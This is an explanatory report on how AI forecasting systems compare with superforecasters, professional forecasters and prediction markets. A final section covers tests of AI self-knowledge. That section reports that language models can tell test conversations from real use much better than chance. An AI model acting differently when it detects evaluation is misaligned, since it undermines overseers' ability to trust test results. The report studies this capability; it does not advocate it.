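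The overall score is the plain average of the market score and the dataset score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Each market question therefore counted about nine times as much as each dataset question in their overall score.

### The July 2026 claim

When the institute relaunched the benchmark in October 2025, the superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend linearly and expected language models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026 the superforecasters still led, and the central estimate had moved to May 2027.

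The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on 16 July 2026. The claim rests on the tournament leaderboard, where several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecaster median. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time.

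On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, as did an anonymous entry. The institute described Cassi's result as a first for any model. It gives the result particular weight because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary board.

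The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the extrapolation from them becomes less reliable over time. It added that the results could shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the institute considered the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

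A p-value of 0.14 means that the test did not detect a difference, either because the difference is small or because there is too little data, so it does not establish parity. With fewer resolved questions, more systems would have been statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A stricter test would set in advance the largest gap that still counts as equal, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

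The entries were elaborate systems rather than plain language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the system Cassi used in late 2025 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. It broke a question into smaller ones, searched for recent news, collected forecasts from several models and had another model weigh their reasoning. On market questions, it then compared its forecast with the market price, and if the two differed a lot, a language model could revise the forecast. By July, Cassi had improved the details but kept the overall design. xAI took a simpler approach, giving its Grok model search tools and averaging eight of its forecasts.

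### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days after the announcement, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, published a reply whose arguments readers can check against the benchmark's design.

Its main objection is that the human forecasts stopped in July 2024 while the AI systems kept improving. The difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for this, and if it worked perfectly, the age of the forecasts wouldn't matter much. But it can't correct for what the entrants have learned about the test. The superforecasters were seeing these kinds of questions for the first time, while AI developers have had two years to study the question templates and data sources. The adjustment also can't show how well superforecasters would do today with current AI tools.

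Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, where professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That evidence has since weakened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer 2026 contest was too small to be statistically significant.

The complaint that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" is partly right. Karger and colleagues describe a group stage that took up about half of the nine days, which contradicts the stronger claim in Good Judgment's April article that the superforecasters did not work in teams. Still, the process was much less extensive than Good Judgment's commercial service, in which at least 16 superforecasters usually work on each question and can update their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench therefore supports a claim of parity with the median forecast of about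 eight superforecasters after nine days' work, but it doesn't test the full commercial service.

Some of the market questions are also easier than the institute's description suggests. Good Judgment pointed to two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can base much of its forecast on sports statistics for the first and temperature records for the second. An average that includes many such questions may be a poor guide for a company that wants to know whether a new government will survive.

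Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey by the institute in which superforecasters raised another problem. The organisers test many systems every two weeks, and one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This is a good reason not to give first place much weight. It is a weaker objection to the July claim, because separate systems from two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, also came close.

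Good Judgment's last objection was that nobody had explored whether the top systems of 2026 were copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers to market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

### The score for copying the price

In August 2026, Dominus examined this question by calculating the score a forecaster would get on market questions for submitting the market price unchanged. Dominus is a pseudonym, so nobody can check the author's qualifications or interests, but the forecasts and scoring code are public and the main calculations are short enough to repeat.

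A forecaster who submitted the market price from the deadline day would have an adjusted score of zero. On 11 August, the average difficulty of the market questions was 0.076935, so this forecaster's index would be (1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26. The price from ten days earlier was slightly less accurate, with an average Brier score 0.007594 higher on the questions where both prices were known. A forecaster who copied that price would have an index of (1 − √0.084529) × 100 = 70.93.

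| Forecast on market questions | Average adjusted score (lower is better) | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's entry of 10 May 2026 | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the deadline day | 0 | 72.3 |
| Market price ten days earlier | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the older price. The institute's own test runs, which gave the same models the same questions with and without the market price, show why. The median index rose from 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 68.1 with it, but the models would have scored higher still if they had repeated the price.

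The superforecasters could see the recorded prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". They still finished well above both prices.

A system that can search the web could reach the deadline-day score by copying. Teams submit on that day, so the system could look up the current price before answering, as Bastani and colleagues pointed out. Dominus considers such copying impossible because the organisers didn't show anyone that price, but this is wrong for systems with web access. The fairer score for them to beat is therefore 72.3, and Cassi's entry and the superforecasters are above it as well.

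#### The 527 tests

Dominus next tested whether luck could explain each entry's difference from the market. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus drew 2,000 random resamples of the entry's questions and recalculated the average. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

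*The Copier Line* begins by describing the 442 entries as worse than the price they were given, but the tests compared them with the deadline-day price, which is more accurate. A model that exactly copied the price in its instructions could therefore be among the 442. The entries also go back to 2024 and include old models and repeated runs of the same model with different prompts. They show that beating a market is hard for language models in general, but they reveal little about the best systems of 2026.

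The number of significantly worse entries rose from 437 to 442 after the correction for multiple tests, although such corrections normally remove results. This is probably because the first count used two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side, while the correction used one-sided tests. With 442 positive results out of 527, the correction accepts p-values up to 442/527 × 5% = 4.2%, which is looser than 2.5%.

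The result that no entry beat the market is weaker evidence than it seems. To pass the correction on its own, an entry would have needed a p-value below 5% ÷ 527, or about 0.0001, but with 2,000 resamples the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005. No entry could therefore have passed alone, and at least six would have had to reach that minimum together. Cassi's p-value was 0.004, so it would have failed even with more resamples. But the test was so demanding that failing it is only weak evidence that Cassi's system has no edge.

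Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test because other people had named them before the analysis began. Without correction, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's fixed human reference from the start. It is much less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named in July because it ranked so high on market questions. Dominus then tested Cassi largely on the same questions.

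#### Resemblance and copying

Comparing forecasts with market prices can't show how a system reached its answers. One anonymous entry in the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, and two others did so on more than half and nearly half of theirs, respectively. This suggests copying, but forecasters can also match the price independently. In about half of all market questions the price is within five points of 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who each consider an event almost impossible will often give nearly the same number.

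There is more direct evidence about the system that the Financial Times backtested on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment quotes the system's explanation before the April 2026 decision, which said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A sensible human forecaster would look at those too, but such a system may do much worse on a question for which no market exists.

Cassi's system may have this weakness. In late 2025, a step that compared its forecasts with the market price improved its overall score by nearly 0.01. The step applied only to market questions, which make up half of the overall score, so it must have improved the market score by nearly 0.02, almost as much as the newer entry's 0.022 lead over the market. The newer version may depend less on the price, but a buyer with questions that no market covers should ask for its results without that step.

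### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 by 10 August, although they had made no new forecasts. The drop came entirely from the way ForecastBench converts scores into the index.

The superforecasters' average Brier score on their resolved market questions is 0.0830, and the market's on the same questions is 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, barely changed between April and August. But ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions to this difference before taking the square root, and that average rose by 37%.

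| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for the deadline-day price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The change affects every entry on the same day, so it can't explain how Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. It does make comparisons between scores from different dates misleading. On market questions, the best AI entry had an index of 75.8 in April and Cassi's had 76.6 in August, an apparent improvement of less than a point. But in adjusted scores, the best AI result went from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better, a larger change than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

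The same problem affects comparisons of error. In April, Good Judgment correctly calculated from the published figures that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would have made it 33% larger. The adjusted score has neither problem, and Dominus sensibly recommends that people quote it instead, along with the score for copying the price.

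### How both findings can be true

AI systems were judged equal to the superforecasters, who appear to beat the market, but no AI system has been shown to beat the market. The results can differ because the two tests treat uncertainty in opposite ways. The July comparison assumed that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate unless the data ruled that out. The market comparison assumed that a system had no edge unless the data showed one after a correction for 527 tests. Noisy data therefore make it easier for a system to be judged equal to the superforecasters and harder for it to be judged better than the market.

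The data on market questions are very noisy. Cassi's adjusted score is 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but combining the two published intervals gives an uncertainty of roughly 0.024 in either direction. Cassi's system could be clearly better on these questions, or it could be worse by about 0.02, which is as large as the overall gap the institute reported in October 2025. The lead on market questions that drew so much attention in July is therefore reasonable evidence that the system isn't far behind the superforecasters, but poor evidence that it is better.

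A forecaster can also match the market's accuracy without adding any information beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested for added information across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It started with a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price, then added a forecaster's predictions and measured how much the fit improved. Adding the superforecasters' predictions typically gave about 9% more probability to what actually happened than using the price alone (a gain of about 0.09 on a logarithmic scale). Adding the language models' predictions gave about 0.1% more (a gain of about 0.001), and this improvement did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

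The difference is striking, but it comes from a single round of human forecasts with 56 market questions. Most of the AI forecasts came from plain models that the institute ran. The outside entries with search tools did somewhat better, although Vaticinus Research, which builds its own forecasting systems, calls this evidence fragile. The study therefore supports the view that a language model alone adds little to a market price, but it doesn't show whether a system like Cassi's adds more.

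### The new superforecaster round

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for quantiles. No results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He had recently talked to people at the institute, but his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July post.

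If the new round follows the 2024 design, superforecasters and current AI systems will answer the same questions at the same time. Nobody would then have to extrapolate across two years, and chance differences between question sets would no longer add noise to the result. Good Judgment expects less from the new round because the human forecasts would start to go out of date again as soon as it ended.

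The first results will probably cover dataset questions, some of which resolve within a week. Market questions take much longer. Of the 90 that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 were still unresolved more than two years later.

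## Live contests with professional forecasters and markets

ForecastBench compares today's AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Metaculus runs a more direct test called FutureEval, in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions at the same time. The professionals won clearly in mid-2025, but in the spring and summer of 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, which is an open contest. Some companies claim that their systems make money on prediction markets.

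### How FutureEval works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, which ran from January to April and had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers competing for $50,000. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later, which made answering by hand impractical. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what the average US petrol price would be in April. In the end, 297 questions counted toward the results.

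Each week, Metaculus drew some of these questions at random for the professionals, whom it chooses for their record on the platform. Of the questions they answered, 99 counted. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots saw neither the forecasts nor the discussion, and answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. Answering late may give the bots a small advantage, because a professional who doesn't return on the last day relies on older news.

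Metaculus picks the ten best bots for the bot team using only the questions that the professionals didn't answer, so lucky guesses that get a bot onto the team don't count again in the comparison.

For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Multiple-choice questions also use the median, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 100%. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages the members' distributions. Outside developers can change their bots during the season, so FutureEval, like an epidemic hub, doesn't test fixed programs.

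### Peer and head-to-head scores

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The score is proper because it is the bots' logarithmic score minus the professionals' logarithmic score, which the bots can't influence.

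The bots can lose many points on a single confident mistake. If the professionals give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points, which would lower their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

A peer score is the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else in the contest, so it depends on who else takes part. If a bot gave 60% to the actual outcome and its two rivals gave 50% and 40%, its peer score is 29. If a third rival had given 80%, the same forecast would earn 10. A developer who compares a bot's peer scores from two contests may be measuring the difference between the two sets of rivals.

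### Six seasons of bots against professionals

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1% less.

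Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the bots and professionals are equally good, as was also true on ForecastBench. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the rough interval in the table. The summer data are therefore compatible with the bots being six points worse or six points better than the professionals.

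The spring result is better evidence that the teams are close. Its gap is larger, but its interval is narrow enough to make a deficit of more than about five points unlikely. Distinguishing a one-point gap from zero would take far more questions than either season had.

Some buyers need to know only how large the bots' deficit could be. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In his July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he reports paying $8 for an answer from FutureSearch's system, which took five minutes. At that price, a buyer might accept a deficit of five points, although the spring result is for ten bots combined and a single bot may do worse.

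It is much more certain that the bots have improved since 2025 than that they now equal professional forecasters. They gained 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the difference. Their further gain between spring and summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

The interval for spring 2026 is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of questions is similar. This suggests that the two teams' forecasts have become more alike. One reason may be that people also use AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. FutureEval may therefore be comparing AI systems with people who use AI.

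#### More wins, but smaller ones

The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Yet the professionals' average lead wasn't statistically significant, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The average score is a better measure than the number of questions won. Counting wins ignores the size of each gain or loss, much as accuracy ignores confidence. A forecaster can win most questions by being slightly more confident than the opponent, for example by giving 97% where the opponent gives 95%, and then lose all those small gains on one surprise.

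The bots' spring scores also differed by question type, at −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical ones. These are small samples, and numerical questions have a weakness that only bots can easily exploit. One question was about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but the scoring at first treated the answer as continuous, as if Airbus could deliver 60.5 aircraft. A bot could score much better by putting all its probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, without knowing any more about Airbus. People enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen and can't easily draw such spikes. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts these questions to a format with separate whole-number outcomes.

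### Individual rankings

The professionals look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals placed in the top ten, and all nine beat every bot. In summer, six professionals placed in the top ten, and four of them beat every bot.

The team result is closer partly because bots gain more from being combined. The professionals read each other's forecasts and comments, so each one's forecast already reflects some of what the others know, while the bots forecast separately. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and the ten bots combined scored −1.25. The single-bot score is more relevant to a customer who plans to buy one bot.

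The individual places are uncertain, however. The top professional in spring had an average peer score of 25.3, with an interval from 18.9 to 31.7, and the highest-placed bot, GreeneiBot2, had 20.5, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.5. Metaculus also ranks by total score, which favours forecasters who answer every question. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen, had an average of 23.2, higher than those of six of the ten professionals, but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions. Its high average may reflect skill, or it may have missed some of the harder questions.

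### Ten good bots or all of them

Adding bots to the team helps only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, with differences within the noise. Larger teams did worse, until scores levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome 11% less probability than the professionals did.

Correlated errors and weak bots may explain this. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging ten equally good forecasters cuts the squared error by 45% compared with one forecaster, and averaging 274 cuts it by 50%. Adding forecasters beyond the first ten therefore gains little, while adding weaker bots can make the average much less accurate. Many bots use the same few language models and news services, so their errors are probably correlated. The full field also includes dozens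 of bots that Metaculus runs to compare models, and some of these bots are fairly weak.

By contrast, favouring the best past performers helped little in epidemic hubs. Good forecasters may be easier to identify on Metaculus because its bots answer hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects, whereas a flu season's forecasts all concern the same epidemic.

### Standard models and specialised systems

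Metaculus runs its own bots, which all use the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot searches for news, forecasts five times and submits a combined answer. The prompt has changed little since 2024, except to handle new question types, so differences between these bots mostly reflect their language models.

A simple bot of this kind used to be among the best. Metaculus's top standard bot finished between first and sixth in each of the first four seasons in the table, but it came 14th of 134 in a tournament in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The bots that overtook it have more elaborate programs, often called scaffolds, around the model. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several kinds of search in parallel, reads screenshots of the pages that will settle each question, and combines repeated forecasts, according to its developer.

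Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In November, Alexander estimated that specialised systems were about six months ahead.

In such estimates, the scaffold's effect is hard to separate from the model's. The best standard bot in spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey used the newer GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Some of the advantage that developers attribute to their scaffolds may therefore come from the newer model. Measuring the scaffold's effect alone would require running the shared prompt and the specialised program on the same model and questions.

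Metaculus's own bots allow a cleaner comparison of reasoning effort. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasons for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored better every time. With GPT-5.1, the average peer score was 11.3 for the longer-reasoning version and 4.6 for the standard one. Eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance, although the pairs aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. The choice of search service made no clear difference.

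The survey of developers was less informative. Of the 33 bot features Metaculus tested, four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Seven of the top ten bots came from hobbyists, so a good result doesn't require a large company. The top ten bots were too close to rank confidently.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots, who compete on about 50 questions a season. Its questions are more public than FutureEval's. Metaculus reveals the crowd's combined forecast during the contest. Copying it could be a strong strategy, because the crowd forecast on the main site has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus often reduces the advantage of copying by scoring forecasts at the moment it reveals the crowd's.

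People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's bot came third. In the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led on 20 August with 661 points, and Ben Shindel was second with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places that day. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, regards these as closer to exhibition results than to a strict head-to-head test. That seems right, because luck matters a lot over 50 questions. When Alexander checked the summer standings in July, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th.

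A bot's rank can also overstate how well it forecasts. One of Metaculus's standard bots, built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ranked 33rd against the 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only some of the questions and had little chance of a high total. Against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

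Together, the Cup, FutureEval and ForecastBench are good evidence that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters in accuracy, but the evidence that the systems are better is weak.

These tests also cover only some kinds of question. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved by May, so they don't measure how well anyone forecasts several years ahead. Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as an unsolved problem. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions.

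Matching the best human forecasters may not mean much on some subjects. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one. One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but Alexander describes a yearly pattern of underestimating AI progress. A contest between people and bots can't reveal an error they share, because the head-to-head score is zero when both are wrong by the same amount.

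### Market prices as a benchmark

A prediction market price is another live benchmark that a company can use without hiring professionals. Traders who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, which tends to keep prices accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. A system could therefore beat the market in those areas without being better at forecasting in general.

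Prophet Arena tests language models on live events from Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. It gives every model the same background information and grades their probabilities with the Brier score. It also calculates how much money each model would have made by betting against the market price. Its first results, in 2025, included promising returns, but the models were slower than the market to take in new information as an event approached.

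The return and the Brier score can favour different models. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 50%. One forecaster puts the probability at 45% and another puts it at 90%. If each buys one contract, each has an expected profit of 10 cents, but their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.41, so the second is a much worse forecaster. With a fixed stake, profit depends only on whether the forecast is on the right side of the price, just as accuracy depends only on whether it is on the right side of 50%.

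Profit becomes a better measure if the trader stakes more when the forecast is further from the price. Let m be the price and q the trader's probability, with q above m. A rule called the Kelly criterion, which gives the fastest long-run growth if the trader's probabilities are right, stakes this share of the trader's money:

(q − m) ÷ (1 − m).

The trader's money is multiplied by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of this factor, times 100, is the trader's head-to-head score against the market price. The change in money for a trader who follows this rule and pays no fees therefore corresponds to a proper score.

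### Claims of trading profits

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports two claims that company founders made to him in person: that Preseen's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Alexander believes both, but the figures rest on the founders' word.

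A real profit would add to the evidence from a benchmark score because it couldn't come from leakage into a backtest. The trades happen before the outcomes, at prices that other people were willing to accept. Easy questions wouldn't inflate the profit either, because their prices are already close to 0 or 100 cents.

The Kalshi claim requires the money to grow about 57,000-fold, or a total of 1,095 head-to-head points. A trader who sizes bets by the Kelly rule and repeatedly pays 40 cents for contracts on events with a true probability of 50% would gain about 2 points per bet. About 540 such bets would reach that total, and a bot could easily make that many in seven months.

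Under the same rule, however, the trader would be betting about $300,000 on a single event by the end. Many markets are too thin for bets that large, with few contracts for sale near the current price. Suppose 200 contracts are available at 40 cents, 300 more at 44 cents and the rest at 50 cents or above. A trader who correctly believes the event has a 45% chance can expect to make $10 on the first group and $3 on the second, but would lose money on average by buying any of the rest. The expected profit is therefore $13 whether the trader has a thousand dollars or a million.

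Alexander asked the founder whether the system could repeat its success over the next seven months. The founder said no, because the system had already taken the easy money and other bots were now competing for it. A large past return from small markets is therefore a poor guide to what a new customer would earn.

Trading costs can also hide a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster correctly estimates a 43% chance and a contract that pays $1 is priced at 40 cents, the expected profit is 3 cents per contract. A 2-cent fee and a 1-cent loss on the gap between buying and selling prices would cancel that profit. A system may therefore be slightly more accurate than the market without making a profit, though a simulation that ignores these costs would show one.

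#### Luck and silent losers

Founders whose systems lost money have little reason to talk about it, so the reported profits are a selected sample. This selection explains large profits less easily than small ones. A trader with no skill who makes only fair bets ends, on average, with as much money as they started with, so their chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about one in 57,000. Even among thousands of such traders, it is unlikely that any would do this.

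A trader with no skill can place bets that have an 80% chance of gaining 25% and a 20% chance of losing everything. If five companies did this, on average four of them could report a 25% gain. Such a claim therefore means little without the period, the amount at risk and the largest loss along the way.

Preseen's contest results make its claim to forecasting skill more believable. Preseen had two bots on FutureEval's spring team and came third in that season's Cup. FutureSearch's bot's average score in FutureEval would have placed it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

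#### Choosing which markets to enter

These profits are compatible with the results from ForecastBench, where no AI system has shown a statistically reliable advantage over market prices. ForecastBench scores a system on every question, while a trader can ignore hundreds of markets and bet on the few where the price looks wrong. A system that is worse than the market on average could therefore still make money. Someone who needs a forecast on a particular question can't choose a different one, so they would learn more from the system's score on all questions than from its trading profits.

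Traders can also profit from speed. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find a mispriced market and model it, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can do this for hundreds of markets a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. A trader who reads such a document before anyone else can make money from it, even with no special ability to predict elections.

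## Testing what an AI system knows about itself and its situation

In public health, "situational awareness" means knowing the present state of an epidemic, which hubs test by scoring nowcasts against later, more complete data. In AI research, the term refers to a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as which tasks it can do or whether a conversation is a test. Language models can now distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. They have been far worse at forecasting their own success on difficult coding tasks, where always answering 50% would have scored better than three leading models of early 2026.

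### Nowcasts of virus variants

During New Zealand's 2025 winter, modellers gave health officials weekly estimates of whether COVID-19, influenza and RSV were rising or falling. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) compared these estimates with the complete data for the season and concluded that the estimates had performed reasonably well.

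The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub runs this kind of check as a contest. Every Wednesday, teams estimate what share of COVID-19 infections each variant causes in each state, for every day from 31 days earlier to 10 days ahead. They have to estimate past days too because laboratories take weeks to sequence samples and publish the results. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the hub's first season, from October 2024 to June 2025. On 19 February 2025, the available data for the country outside California showed variant 25A jumping from under 25% to 50% in the latest week, but the fuller data showed a much more gradual rise.

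Scientists regularly split variants into new ones, so the hub has to fix which variants the teams are estimating. Each Monday, its software lists up to nine common variants and groups the rest as "other". Ninety days after the deadline, the hub retrieves the sequences for the period and classifies them using the virus's family tree from when the teams made their estimates, so a variant that scientists have since split in two still counts as one.

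The main evaluation covers only days for which no sequences were available at the deadline, about 90% of the total. On the other days, a team could improve its score by moving its estimate towards the partial count, even if it believed the true share was different. For full probabilistic estimates, the evaluators use the energy score, a proper score for several quantities at once.

The baseline pools all US sequences and gives every state the same estimate. Outside California, none of the three submitted models beat it on the Brier score, although the best one nearly tied (a relative score of 1.003). In California, two models from the state's health department did slightly better than the baseline (0.98 and 0.99), probably because they had more local data and got it sooner. The organisers ran the baseline retrospectively for dates before April 2025, using the data available at the time, so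 part of the comparison is a backtest.

### Carrying the requirements over to AI

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure situational awareness in AI models. It covers seven components, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). One of them asks models whether short excerpts come from tests or real use. Laine and colleagues also asked models to predict their own outputs, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did somewhat well.

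A model's correct answer about itself may come from its training data or its prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is GPT-4o, which it probably learned from one of these sources. Once a dataset is public, its questions and answers can also enter the training data of later models. Answers to questions about a model's own future outputs are harder to leak this way, because they differ between models and don't exist until someone runs the model.

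The table applies a hub's requirements to three kinds of self-knowledge.

| | Its own answers | Its own success | Whether a conversation is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to fix in advance | one version's answer to a given prompt | whether one version completes a task within a set budget | whether a transcript came from a test |
| Source of truth | a separate run of the model | checks of the finished work that the model can't see | records of where the transcript came from |
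| Simple baseline | the most common answer, or another model's prediction | the past success rate | the share of tests in the sample, or a classifier that uses only surface features |
| Suitable proper score | Brier or logarithmic score over the possible answers | Brier score | Brier score |
| Possible leaks | clues in the prompt | published solutions, or solving the task before forecasting | published test items, or clues in the transcript |

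Studies already fix their targets and check predictions against real outcomes. Many include a simple baseline, but fewer use a proper scoring rule. The researchers usually keep the correct answers themselves, whereas a hub would give that job to an outside group.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour. A typical question asked for the second character of the answer Llama would give to a certain prompt. They also trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted Llama's answers on new tasks, and the researchers ran Llama separately to get its actual answers.

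If the training examples were the only source of knowledge, the two models should have predicted Llama's answers about equally well. Llama was right 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8%. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%, so neither model was simply better at the task.

The advantage didn't extend to every task. Models couldn't beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a response or the name of a story's main character. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

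The choice of the second model may explain some of the gap. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences between two models could produce such an advantage without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes work that found models predict similar models better, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. A fair test therefore needs a second model that closely resembles the first. This dispute matters to anyone who would trust a model's reports where nobody can check them, but not to someone who only wants accurate predictions.

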